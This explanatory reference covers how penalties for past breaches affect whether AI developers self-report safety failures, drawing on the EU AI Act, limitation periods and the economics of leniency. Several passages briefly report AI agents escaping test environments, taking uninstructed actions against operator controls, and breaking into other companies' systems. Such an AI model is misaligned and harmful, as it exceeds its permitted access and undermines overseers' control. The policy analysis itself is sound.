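# How lookback enforcement affects whether AI developers report their own safety failures

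## What lookback enforcement is, and why it matters for reporting AI failures

Lookback enforcement means penalizing a company for a past breach of a duty that already applied at the time. Tax, competition and environmental authorities do this. They often learn of the breach only because the company reported it. This makes the practice delicate, because the people deciding whether to report know roughly how far back the penalties can go.

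The European Union and a few US states require frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, to manage certain risks and report certain failures. Officials depend heavily on the companies themselves for information about these failures, so it matters whether the prospect of being penalized for past breaches makes a developer more or less willing to report.

### Old duties and new rules

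Lookback enforcement penalizes a past violation of a duty that already existed at the time. For example, a developer might fail to report a serious incident in October 2026, although the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires a report. If the European Commission finds out in 2029 and fines the company, that is lookback enforcement. A retroactive rule creates the duty after the fact. An example would be a 2029 law that requires reports of harmless test failures and applies to one the developer kept quiet about in 2026, when no law required a report. The developer could have avoided the Commission's fine by obeying the law in force in 2026, but obeying that law would not have protected it from the retroactive rule.

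Courts are wary of laws that increase the penalty for past conduct, as well as laws that make past conduct unlawful. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the US Supreme Court considered whether damages that Congress added to workplace discrimination suits in 1991 applied to earlier conduct. The harassment Landgraf suffered was already unlawful, but the Court's test for retroactivity, in the text that ChanRobles reproduces, also covers a statute that would increase a party's "liability for past conduct". Such a statute does not apply retroactively unless Congress clearly meant it to. Venable's *Workplace Labor Update* (1994), a law firm's bulletin, explains that employees suing over events before November 21, 1991 could claim only the older remedies, such as reinstatement and back pay. A regulator that applies the old penalty to an old breach is therefore on firmer legal ground than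 one that applies a new, heavier penalty.

### How far back an authority can go

A limitation period is the time after a breach within which an authority may still impose a penalty. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs fines on providers of general-purpose AI models, sets it at five years from the day of the conduct. A lookback period is the number of past years that an authority examines or that a company reporting a breach must account for. It can be shorter than the limitation period, since an authority that can penalize breaches from the past five years may ask about only two. The lookback period often matters more to a company deciding whether to report, because it determines how many past years the report must cover.

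If a breach continues or recurs, the Commission's five-year period begins only on the day the breach ends. If the Commission treats a failure to report as a continuing breach, the period does not start while the developer stays silent. Reporting would at least start it, which gives the developer a reason to come forward. But under the same article of the regulation, an investigative step such as a request for information restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years (longer if the case goes to court). A report that prompts the Commission to ask questions can therefore prolong a company's exposure to a fine, which gives it a reason to hesitate.

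A grace period is a time when duties apply but the authority cannot yet enforce them. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models had one. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, companies were expected to comply with the EU's code of practice from August 2025, with enforcement beginning in August 2026.

### Leniency, amnesty and safe harbor

Authorities can encourage companies to report their own failures by offering leniency, an amnesty or a safe harbor. Leniency is a standing promise of a lower penalty, or none, for those who self-report. An amnesty is a time-limited offer to settle past breaches on reduced terms. Companies have to decide on an amnesty by its deadline, but they can put off a leniency application for years if they think nobody else will expose them. A safe harbor is a legal protection that covers defined conduct or reports if stated conditions are met,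 so a company that meets them does not depend on an official's discretion.

Writers on AI policy use these terms more loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading developers, uses "safe harbor" to mean reduced penalties or immunity for companies that find violations through systematic auditing, disclose them promptly and correct them, with exclusions for some serious or bad-faith cases. The reduced penalties are closer to leniency. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, uses the stricter sense of a provision that protects developers from legal liability arising from their participation in a reporting framework.

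### What a developer might report

A self-report is a company's disclosure of its own failure to an authority, whether or not a law requires it. A blog post about the same failure is a public disclosure, and a developer can make either without the other.

The failure may be an incident, in which an AI system harms someone or breaks into something, or a near miss, which did no harm but could have. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents and separate both from hazards, which are flaws in a system that have not yet led to any event. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that US federal guidance from October 2026 defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls,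 whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. An agent that escapes its test environment but affects nothing outside it is a near miss to Wei and Heim, and could be a full incident under the federal definition.

A developer might also report a dangerous capability found in testing, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, before anything has gone wrong. Commitments to do so have been largely voluntary. *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, quotes a promise by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to notify a US government entity if a model needs protections above a stated level. The institute's later edition, *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), describes an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body,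 to share information with one another on threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances.

Finally, a developer might report a missed safety duty, such as an evaluation it skipped or an incident it should have reported a year earlier. Lookback enforcement affects this kind of report most directly, because the missed duty is itself the breach. The other kinds of report may describe events that broke no law, and the developer's legal exposure then comes from related conduct that an investigation uncovers.

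### Why outsiders depend on the developer

Much of what can go wrong happens inside the company, on models the public has never used, and is recorded in the company's own logs. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a criminological study of AI agents that broke their limits, says the developer "also controls the record, the labels, and the timing". Fischer and Presta (2026) make much the same complaint in *AI Goes Off Script* about who decides what to report after AI breakouts.

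The public learned of the summer 2026 incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the AI firms' own public disclosures, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance think tank. Several of these routes don't depend on the developer, so staying silent may not keep an incident hidden. But a victim usually sees only its own end of the event. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) list what outsiders still needed to ask after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models: how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, and how long detection took. They would also ask whether the developer had seen similar incidents before, and an honest answer to that could reveal several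 years of history.

Developers do not see everything either. *Deviant Machines* lists the known undercounts. OpenAI's monitors covered 20 percent of samples in the training and testing runs behind two reported cases, and Anthropic's first scan of its records missed one of four incidents. Transluce, an independent research group, used public traces to move the earliest known activity of rogue agents from May 2026 back to March, and possibly to November 2025. A company can therefore report an incident in good faith and later discover an older and larger problem behind it, which gives developers reason to fear a long lookback period even when they have hidden nothing.

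### The four costs of a report

Reporting a safety failure can expose a developer to regulatory penalties, prosecution, follow-on claims (private lawsuits that rely on facts revealed by a self-report or an official decision), and loss of reputation or business. A regulator controls only some of these consequences.

| Cost | Who imposes it | Can the regulator waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory penalties | The regulator that receives the report, and sometimes others | Yes, but only its own |
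| Prosecution | Public prosecutors | No, unless it also prosecutes or the prosecutors agree |
| Follow-on claims | Injured people, customers, investors | No; this generally takes legislation |
| Loss of reputation or business | Customers, partners, the press | No, though confidentiality can soften it |

The law firm Latham & Watkins says companies that fail to meet EU reporting obligations can face administrative fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and that authorities may restrict or withdraw a product. According to Merken and Scarcella (2026) in the Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, the US Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its systems by concealing known weaknesses. One regulator's leniency does not bind another, so a waiver from EU regulators would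 not stop the commission.

Merken and Scarcella also write that when an AI system does something criminal, US prosecutors could use existing fraud, securities and computer-crime laws and argue that the company recklessly or knowingly allowed it. Records of earlier incidents matter in such a case even if no one penalizes those incidents themselves, because a company with three similar incidents on record will find it much harder to say that the fourth was a surprise.

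The same goes for private lawsuits. Hoefer points out that a candid report records what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, which is as useful to a plaintiff as to a safety researcher. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has tried to reassure companies that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That helps somewhat, but a plaintiff who has the dates and the engineers' account can do without an admission. Wei and Heim cite a survey of healthcare providers in which 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to submit incident reports if courts could not order their release. What individuals say they would do is weaker evidence than what companies have done, but a regulator usually cannot grant the protection these physicians wanted on its own.

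Arnold and Llerena expect that while reporting remains almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will attract more scrutiny than those that do not cooperate. That damage to their reputation would come from the public, and a regulator can do little about it except keep the report confidential or require every competitor to report too.

### Two opposing hypotheses

One hypothesis is that a long lookback period encourages reporting. The longer an authority can act on an unreported breach, the more time a researcher, a victim or a former employee has to reveal it. A company might reasonably wait out a one-year limit, but waiting out a limit of five or ten years looks much riskier, particularly if the authority offers leniency to those who come forward.

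The opposing hypothesis is that a long lookback period discourages reporting because it makes reporting more expensive. Suppose a developer discovers in 2028 that a gap in its monitoring has hidden reportable incidents since 2026. If the regulator examines only the current year, admitting the gap costs the developer one year of penalties. If the regulator examines all three years, admitting it costs three years of penalties and gives plaintiffs three years of evidence. To avoid this, the developer might fix the gap without reporting it.

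Fear of enforcement can also affect how hard a company looks for failures in the first place. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, cites evidence from cyber insurance that firms bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and argues that there is no reason to expect AI to be immune. Wei and Heim also warn that firms afraid of litigation may deliberately keep less documentation. A developer with a large volume of old agent logs has some choice about how thoroughly to search them, and if it never searches, it will have no failures from those logs to report.

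Both hypotheses can be true at once, because a longer lookback period raises the expected penalty both for staying silent and for reporting. Which rises more depends on how likely discovery is without a report, how much a report reduces the total penalty, and whether the company can report the new failure without exposing the old ones. If it can, the second hypothesis is much weaker.

### What nobody has measured

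No published study appears to measure how AI developers' reporting responds to lookback enforcement. The closest is *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which matches 1,901 AI incidents with companies' periodic filings and checks whether each company had disclosed that type of risk when the incident began, and whether it did so in its next filing. It examines what companies tell investors and does not consider how long after a violation a regulator can punish them. Wei and Heim leave interviews, experiments and industry surveys to future research.

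Such a study would be hard to do now. The duties are new, so there is little history to examine, and few developers have had to decide whether to disclose an old breach. Counting reports would not be enough anyway. If reports doubled after a regulator extended its reach, developers might be more candid or might be having more failures, and telling the two apart requires some idea of how many failures went unreported. *Deviant Machines* calls this number the "dark figure", a term from criminology, and finds that it is a structural feature of the AI record. For now the evidence has to come from economic theory, from how developers and authorities behaved in 2025 and 2026, and from fields such as tax and competition law, where regulators have been asking companies to disclose old breaches for much longer.

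## When reporting pays: the economics of self-reporting and past breaches

Economists usually assume that a company deciding whether to break a rule weighs its gain against the expected fine, which is the size of the fine times the chance of having to pay it. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, use the example of a breach that does $1,000 of harm and that the authority detects one time in four. A $4,000 fine makes the expected fine equal to the harm. A $10,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of detection would deter equally well and cost less to enforce, at least for companies that don't mind risk.

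That calculation concerns the decision to break the rule. Self-reporting adds a later decision about whether to disclose the breach, when the company knows about it and the authority doesn't.

### The basic result

Suppose the authority detects a breach with probability p = 0.4 and then imposes a fine F = 100. A company that keeps quiet expects to pay 40, so reporting is cheaper if the authority charges 39 to companies that come forward.

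Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show that a discount for reporting need not make the breach itself more tempting. Here, the discount of 61 replaces an expected cost of 40 with a certain cost of 39, so almost every company that 40 would have deterred is still deterred. If the authority charges exactly 40 for a reported breach, the difference disappears. (Kaplow and Shavell assume that a company reports when the two options cost the same.) Arun Malik, writing independently in 1993 about pollution that occurs at random, also found that self-reporting can achieve the same compliance at lower cost.

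Self-reporting saves on enforcement. Imagine 1,000 companies, of which 300 commit the breach. To give each company a 40 percent chance of inspection, the authority must inspect 400 of them. If the 300 report, it needs to inspect only 40 percent of the other 700, which is 280. The same 300 companies commit the breach, but the authority makes 120 fewer inspections. It can't stop inspecting the 700, even though they have done nothing wrong, because nobody would report if they could not be caught.

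Companies that dislike uncertainty also gain, because reporting replaces an uncertain penalty with a known one, and they might pay somewhat more than 40 for that. But the authority now has to process a payment from every offender, including the 60 percent it would never have caught. By Kaplow and Shavell's formula, at p = 0.4 reporting saves money overall only if an inspection costs more than one and a half times as much as processing a payment. Illegal left turns don't meet that condition, but frontier AI developers easily do, because they are few and expensive to inspect.

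The discount has to be larger when detection is less likely. If the authority would detect only one breach in twenty, the expected penalty for silence is 5, so the penalty for reporting has to be below 5. Inspectors' mistakes also make a larger discount necessary. If they overlook a quarter of the breaches they examine, the expected penalty for silence falls from 40 to 30. Kaplow and Shavell think real authorities often offer too little, giving modest reductions even where the chance of punishment is well below one. If an AI failure is recorded only in the developer's own logs, the chance of detection may be close to zero, and then only a nearly full waiver would make reporting worthwhile. A smaller discount is enough once a victim has noticed the break-in and investigators are working out whose agent did it.

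Reporting can also limit the damage. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, added clean-up to the model. Rablen and Samuel (2021), in *Self-reporting and Market Structure*, summarize the result: companies that self-report always clean up, while those that don't clean up only when the authority catches them. They also credit Innes with showing that companies waste less effort on avoiding detection when they can report instead. For an AI developer, clean-up might mean cutting off an agent that still has access to someone else's servers, or telling other companies about a security hole they share. Clean-up helps most in the first days after an incident. By the time an authority is looking back three years, there may be little left to clean up.

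None of this guarantees better compliance. Kaplow and Shavell show that behavior stays the same if the inspection rate is fixed, but once reporting makes inspections cheaper, the best rate may be higher or lower than before. Rablen and Samuel study industries with few competitors, a fair description of frontier AI. They find that adopting self-reporting can raise or lower compliance, depending on how many firms compete and whether inspection costs grow with a firm's size.

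### Adding past breaches

The offenders in Kaplow and Shavell's model have no earlier violations, but a developer with a new incident to report may have left older ones unreported. The extension that follows, and the later calculations that use the same numbers, are this reference's own arithmetic, not published results.

Let L be the number of past years in which the company committed the breach, and f the fine for each of those years. Let R be the penalty for the current breach if the company reports it, and q the chance that the report exposes the past. If the authority catches a silent company, it charges for everything, so silence costs

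p(F + Lf).

Reporting costs the penalty for the current breach plus the risk of paying for the old ones:

R + qLf.

The company reports if reporting costs no more than silence, which rearranges to

(q − p)Lf ≤ pF − R.

The right-hand side is what the company saves on the current breach by reporting. The left-hand side is the extra amount it expects to pay for past breaches if it reports. When q is larger than p, that extra amount grows with each past year of breaches, and a company with enough such years does not report.

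With F = 100, f = 30, p = 0.4, R = 20 and q = 0.8, reporting saves the company 20 on the current breach, but each past year adds 12 more to the cost of reporting than to the cost of silence. With one past year, reporting costs 44 and silence costs 52, so the company reports. With two, reporting costs 68 and silence costs 64, so it doesn't. If reporting instead settles the past breaches, so that q = 0, it costs 20 however many past years there are.

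| Past years of breach (L) | Cost of silence | Cost of a report that will probably expose the past (q = 0.8) | Cost of a report that settles the past (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 52 | 44 | 20 |
| 2 | 64 | 68 | 20 |
| 3 | 76 | 92 | 20 |
| 5 | 100 | 140 | 20 |

With q = 0, each added year makes reporting more attractive, because it adds 12 to the cost of silence and nothing to the cost of reporting. With q = 0.8, each added year makes reporting less attractive. If q equals p, the history makes no difference. So whether a longer lookback encourages or discourages reporting depends on whether reporting lowers or raises the chance of paying for past breaches.

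An authority can get this protection without forgiving the past entirely. Suppose it asks companies that report for a full account and charges them a reduced penalty for each past year. Staying silent has an expected cost of 12 per past year (0.4 × 30), so if the reduced penalty is below 12, a longer history encourages reporting. If it is 15, each past year discourages reporting slightly, but reporting also saves 20 on the current breach, so it is still cheaper than silence for a company with up to six past years.

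Capping the number of past years that reporters answer for also works. If reporters are liable for at most two past years while silent companies remain liable for all of them, reporting never costs more than 68. A company with three past years reports (68 against 76), and so does one with ten. Oddly, only the company with exactly two past years stays silent, because the cap doesn't reduce its liability. A long limitation period therefore encourages reporting as long as the lookback period for reporters stays short, and tax authorities have built offshore disclosure programs around that difference.

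Heavier fines can encourage or discourage reporting. If the fine for each past year rises from 30 to 60, even a company with one past year stays silent, because reporting would cost it 68 and silence 64. If only F, the fine for the current breach, rises from 100 to 150 while R stays at 20, companies with up to three past years report. Better detection helps more. If p, the chance of detection, rises from 0.4 to 0.6, companies with up to six past years report, because silence becomes riskier for both the current breach and the old ones. Independent researchers who trace rogue agents from public data may therefore do more to encourage reporting than a regulator who doubles the penalty for old breaches.

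The calculation favors reporting in one respect, because it assumes that an authority that catches the current breach will also find all the old ones. Old agent logs are bulky and hard to interpret, so an investigator might well miss half the history. Silence with two past years of breaches would then cost 52 instead of 64, compared with 68 for reporting.

### Looking before reporting

A company can report only what it has found. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) argues that holding companies liable for their employees' crimes can discourage them from monitoring those employees. Monitoring reduces a company's liability by deterring some wrongdoing, but increases it by uncovering more of the wrongdoing that still occurs.

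*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) gives an example in which monitoring prevents offenses but raises the company's expected fines. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the government detects each offense with probability 1/5, so the company expects to pay one full fine. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the probability of detection rises to 1/2, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of the monitoring. A heavier fine doesn't remove this disincentive to monitor, because it raises the expected fines in both cases in proportion.

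The effect doesn't always deter companies from monitoring. If monitoring left only two offenses, each with a one-in-three chance of detection, the company would expect to pay two-thirds of a fine and might well monitor. It would still gain far less than society, because it would save a third of a fine while the public would be spared three offenses.

Arlen and Kraakman argue that a company that monitors may be unable to keep the results to itself, because prosecutors can subpoena corporate records, some laws pay employees to come forward, and managers can be personally liable for failing to report. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*, the 1994 and 1997 articles helped lead to deferred and non-prosecution agreements, under which US prosecutors hold off on prosecuting companies that accept certain conditions.

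In a well-known case from environmental law, the Coors Brewing Company carried out a costly review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. The state's health department then used the company's own disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), who describe the case in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, note that the department would never have known about the violations without the review.

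In Pfaff and Sanchirico's model, a company doesn't know what harm it is doing until it pays for an audit. The audit leaves a paper trail, which raises the chance that the regulator will find the harm. They show that ordinary fines make the company audit too little, for two reasons. First, the audit may find harms that cost too much to fix, in which case it has only made a fine more likely. Second, when the audit finds harms worth fixing, the company undervalues the fix, because it compares the cost with the small expected fine it would have faced without the audit.

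Suppose a developer is deciding whether to search two years of old agent logs. Pfaff and Sanchirico use detection chances of 15 percent for a company that hasn't investigated and 30 percent for one that has. If the logs contain a reportable incident and the fine is 100, the developer's expected fine is 15 if it never searches and 30 if it searches and says nothing. A developer that had already searched would therefore report in exchange for a reduced penalty of 25, but one that hadn't would not start searching. To make searching worthwhile, the penalty has to be below 15 by enough to cover the cost of the search. An authority that sets its discount by watching companies that already know about their breaches will therefore make it too small to persuade the others to search.

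Developers have especially little incentive to search old logs. Arlen argues that monitoring deters future wrongdoing, but Arlen and Kraakman point out that a one-off audit after the event doesn't raise the chance of catching later offenses unless the company repeats it. The company Pfaff and Sanchirico describe can escape a fine by fixing what it finds, but a developer that missed a report due in 2026 can't go back and file it on time. The remaining reasons to search are the chance of finding something still dangerous, such as an open security hole, and whatever value the developer places on knowing. These reasons do carry weight, as Anthropic's search of its own records in 2026 shows. But it would be unwise to count on every developer doing the same, or on any of them looking very hard.

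Both pairs of authors favor larger penalties for companies that don't look for their own breaches. Arlen and Kraakman would keep penalties high and reduce them for companies that monitor, investigate and report. Pfaff and Sanchirico would fine companies more if they hadn't investigated, so that a company expects to pay the same whether it looks or not. A regulator usually can't tell how hard a company has looked, so they suggest relying on clues.

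One clue to whether a company investigated itself is how the regulator found the breach. Suppose that a revealing internal document helps uncover 70 percent of the detected violations at companies that investigated and 20 percent at companies that didn't. The regulator can then charge one and a third times the harm when there is such a document and eight times the harm when there isn't, and the expected fine equals the harm whether or not the company investigated. (The published text gives the lower multiple as one-third, but the calculation only works with one and a third.) Under this rule, an AI developer's internal incident review would count in its favor even when investigators found it by subpoena. Pfaff and Sanchirico also propose an extra fine for harms that the company would have fixed if it had investigated. The closest equivalent for a developer would be a surcharge for missing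 an incident that a routine search of its logs would have found.

A company that has investigated itself still chooses what to report. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that companies might disclose minor harms to avoid scrutiny of serious ones. In Kaplow and Shavell's fuller model, which has many grades of harm, the authority guards against this by continuing to examine companies that admit to minor breaches. It examines them less often the graver the breach they admit, and leaves alone only those that confess to the worst. By that logic, a developer that reports a harmless near miss should still expect scrutiny.

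### Where the model falls short

Kaplow and Shavell's basic model assumes that offenders know they have broken the rule, but they acknowledge that real offenders may not, as when a firm is unaware that a chemical it uses is on a regulated list. AI developers work under new rules that few decisions have interpreted. If a developer's lawyers think there is a 50% chance that an old near miss was reportable, the expected penalty for staying silent falls from 40 to 20. Reporting also carries a penalty of 20, so it has no advantage if filing the report concedes that the near miss was reportable. The European Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission reduces this problem somewhat.

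The model also covers a single encounter, while a developer deals with the same regulator for years. A report may attract inspectors. If it raised the chance of detecting next year's breach from 0.4 to 0.5, that would add 10 to the cost of reporting. Reporting would then still cost less than silence for a developer with no past breaches (30 against 40), but more for one with a year of them (54 against 52). On the other hand, a record of candor might earn the company some benefit of the doubt. Companies may also put off reporting if they expect a better offer later, a familiar problem with repeated tax amnesties. The model also leaves out rivals with something to confess, though cartel authorities get much of their information from members racing to report first.

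Whether a developer reports also depends on whether it trusts the authority to keep its word. Pfaff and Sanchirico describe the US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, the best-known offer of this kind at the time, as a guideline for prosecutors' discretion and settlement talks. A company can't rely on a guideline as it could on a statute. Suppose a developer with no past breaches believes the authority might charge the full 100 after promising 20. It reports only if it puts the chance of a broken promise at one in four or less, since at one in four the expected cost of reporting is 40, the same as staying silent. One prominent case like Coors could push a whole industry's estimate above one in four.

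Even if the regulator keeps its promise of leniency, that promise covers only its own penalties. Suppose follow-on claims and lost business would cost the company 50 if the failure became known, and a report always makes it known. With R = 20, reporting costs 70 and silence costs 60. The regulator could still make reporting the less expensive choice by waiving its penalty entirely, which lowers the cost of reporting to 50. If the outside costs are 100, however, reporting costs 100 even with a full waiver, while silence costs 80. At p = 0.4, no leniency from the regulator is enough once the outside costs exceed two-thirds of the fine, which could easily happen to a large developer facing lawsuits from customers and investors.

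Finally, generous leniency can weaken deterrence before any breach occurs. Kaplow and Shavell's result depends on the reporter paying about as much as silence would cost. The lookback example charged reporters 20 where silence cost 40, so a company that stood to gain 30 by skipping a safety evaluation would now skip it and report afterwards. Forgiving past breaches as well weakens deterrence much more. In the last row of the table, a company with five past years of breaches and a current one pays 20 for all six, when silence would have cost it 100. If companies know in advance that a report will settle everything, the earlier years add nothing to what they pay. Guerrero and Innes found a similar effect in US state pollution data, where limited immunity for self-reported violations tended to reduce pollution and sweeping immunity increased it.

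In theory, applying Kaplow and Shavell's rule to each year separately avoids the trade-off. The authority charges reporters just under 40 for the current breach and just under 12 for each past year. Every company then reports, whatever its history, and a breach costs almost exactly what it did before. But these charges leave almost no margin for lawsuits, broken promises or the cost of searching old logs, and lowering them to create that margin sacrifices some deterrence.

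It can create the margin without that loss by raising the penalty for silence alone. For example, it could double both fines for companies that don't report, to 200 and 60, and leave what reporters pay unchanged. *Truth or Consequences* (Livernois and McKenna, 1996) reaches a related conclusion about pollution standards, finding that once companies have a duty to report, lower fines for the breach itself can increase compliance under plausible conditions. So an authority that wants to encourage reporting and still deter breaches has reason to concentrate its penalties on concealment, up to the legal maximum.

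## The EU AI Act: a year of duties before enforcement, and fines that can reach back five years

The AI Act lets the European Commission fine a developer for failing to report a serious incident, and fine it again for giving a false account when the Commission asks. It does not guarantee a lower fine to a developer that comes forward. It is partly unsettled how far back the fines can reach, because developers' duties began a year before the Commission could enforce them.

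### The timetable

The grace period for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks, ran from August 2, 2025 to August 2, 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says providers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply. It adds that the AI Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change these dates.

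Incident reporting is one of several extra duties for models "with systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice on these duties assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have them. Their statement, which appears with the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the code, *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples. All three came out before August 2025, so they have the later deadline. If an agent running on one of them caused an incident in early 2026, the model's developer may have had no duty under the Act to report it. A developer searching its old logs therefore needs to know which model each agent used to tell whether it missed a report.

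### How the five years run

Article 10 of the European Commission's implementing regulation on fines lists four steps that restart the five-year limitation period: a request for documents or information, a request for access to a model, an invitation to a structured dialogue (a formal stage before the Commission demands changes), and the opening of proceedings. Any other action the Commission takes for its investigation also restarts the period. The total can exceed ten years only if a challenge before the EU's Court of Justice pauses the period.

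Suppose a developer breaks a duty on September 1, 2025, in a single act that ends that day. If the Commission does nothing, its power to fine the developer lapses in early September 2030. If it sends the developer a request for information about the matter on October 15, 2026, the five-year period restarts and runs until mid-October 2031. Opening proceedings in June 2031 would restart the period again, but the ten-year limit would still prevent a fine after early September 2035, unless the case goes to court.

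| What happens after a breach on September 1, 2025 | Last date for a fine |
|---|---|
| The Commission takes no step | Early September 2030 |
| The Commission requests information on October 15, 2026 | Mid-October 2031 |
| The same request, and the Commission opens proceedings in June 2031 | Early September 2035 |
| The Commission takes no step, but the breach continues until March 1, 2027 | Early March 2032 |

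The last row could describe a developer that filed an incident report 18 months after it was due in September 2025, if the Commission treats the failure to report as a continuing breach.

The regulation does not settle whether a routine request for information restarts the five-year clock on fines. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the Commission's first formal requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world and asked about general matters such as security and external evaluation. The regulation restarts the clock for action "in respect of" particular conduct, so a developer with an unreported incident could argue that a general question about security does not restart it for an incident the Commission has never heard of.

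Delay can also raise the maximum fine. The European Commission's online text of *Article 101* bases the 3 percent maximum on worldwide turnover "in the preceding financial year". In EU competition cases, similar wording refers to the year before the decision. If the same reading applies here, the maximum fine for a 2025 breach would rise from €300 million to €1.8 billion for a developer whose turnover grows from €10 billion in 2025 to €60 billion in 2030. A fast-growing company therefore has some reason to settle an old breach early.

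### Whether the Commission can fine breaches from the first year

The duty clearly existed in the first year. In the European Commission's online FAQ *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office wrote that providers "must comply" during the year before its enforcement powers began. The time limit in Article 10 runs from the day of the conduct, with no exception for conduct before August 2026. The Act has set out the maximum fine since 2024, so a developer that neglected a duty in September 2025 could have known how much it might be fined. On this view, a fine for first-year conduct would be ordinary lookback enforcement.

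Developers would answer that the penalty is new, even for breaches of an existing duty. The Act delayed Article 101, which contains the fining power, until August 2, 2026. Article 49 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied when an offense took place. It refers to criminal offenses, but EU courts have applied the same principle to competition fines. The Commission could not fine model providers in September 2025, so any fine for conduct that month would be heavier than the penalty at the time. The US Supreme Court raised a similar concern in *Landgraf* about applying new damages to earlier conduct that was already unlawful.

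Whether developers can expect leniency for mistakes made in the year before enforcement depends largely on why the Act allowed that year. The Future of Life Institute's overview of the enforcement rules calls it an adjustment period for providers, which suggests that they should not be fined later for mistakes they made while adjusting. But the AI Office also used the year to build the structures and skills it needed for enforcement. If the delay was for the regulator's benefit, developers have less reason to expect leniency.

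One possible precedent is a decision by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. In October 2020, acting on behalf of data protection authorities across the EU, it fined the hotel group Marriott £18.4 million over a hack of guest records that began in 2014. The fine covered only the part of the breach from May 25, 2018, when the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, began to apply.

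Marriott helps developers less than it first appears to. The GDPR's duties and fines began to apply on the same day, so the regulator never had to choose between two dates. Under the AI Act they began a year apart, and the decision doesn't show which date counts. Marriott is more useful for breaches that began before the Commission's powers did and continued afterwards. If a developer neglected to assess a model's risks from September 2025 to March 2027, a regulator following Marriott would fine it for the seven months after those powers began, whatever a court decided about the eleven months before.

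The Commission therefore has a strong legal basis for fining breaches that continued past August 2, 2026, but its basis for fining those that ended earlier is doubtful. It has not yet fined anyone under Article 101, so no court has ruled on the question, and the AI Office has not taken a position in its FAQ on fines for the first year.

This doubt does little to encourage reporting, because a developer that finds an unreported incident from early 2026 can't tell whether admitting it could lead to a fine. The Commission could remove the doubt by announcing that it won't fine completed breaches from the year before enforcement. Such leniency would weaken deterrence less than usual, since that year is over and no developer can commit more breaches in it.

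### What a developer must report, and when

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice turns this into deadlines, which act legal sets out:

| Type of harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
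| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer must then send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The code is voluntary. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but Meta has not signed. A company that has not signed still has the duty in Article 55, but without fixed deadlines.

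Under the code, reporting deadlines run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. A developer that searches its logs in 2028, finds an incident from 2026 and reports it within days has therefore met the deadline. This makes searching old logs less risky than if every old incident counted as a late report. But the Commission could still ask why a company with a duty to keep track of incidents took two years to notice one. Signatories would also find it harder to claim they didn't know, because the code requires them to monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases and to give outsiders a way to report incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary (2025).

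The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the evidence and the company's response. The final report adds a root cause analysis, including any safeguards that failed, and any patterns from the company's monitoring that it can reasonably connect to the incident, such as data on near misses. A candid report can therefore reveal near misses that broke no rule but help show negligence, which matters because the Commission can fine only intentional or negligent breaches.

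Signatories must also keep their records for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. That is as long as the basic limitation period but shorter than the ten-year limit, so in year eight the Commission could be investigating an incident whose records the developer has lawfully deleted.

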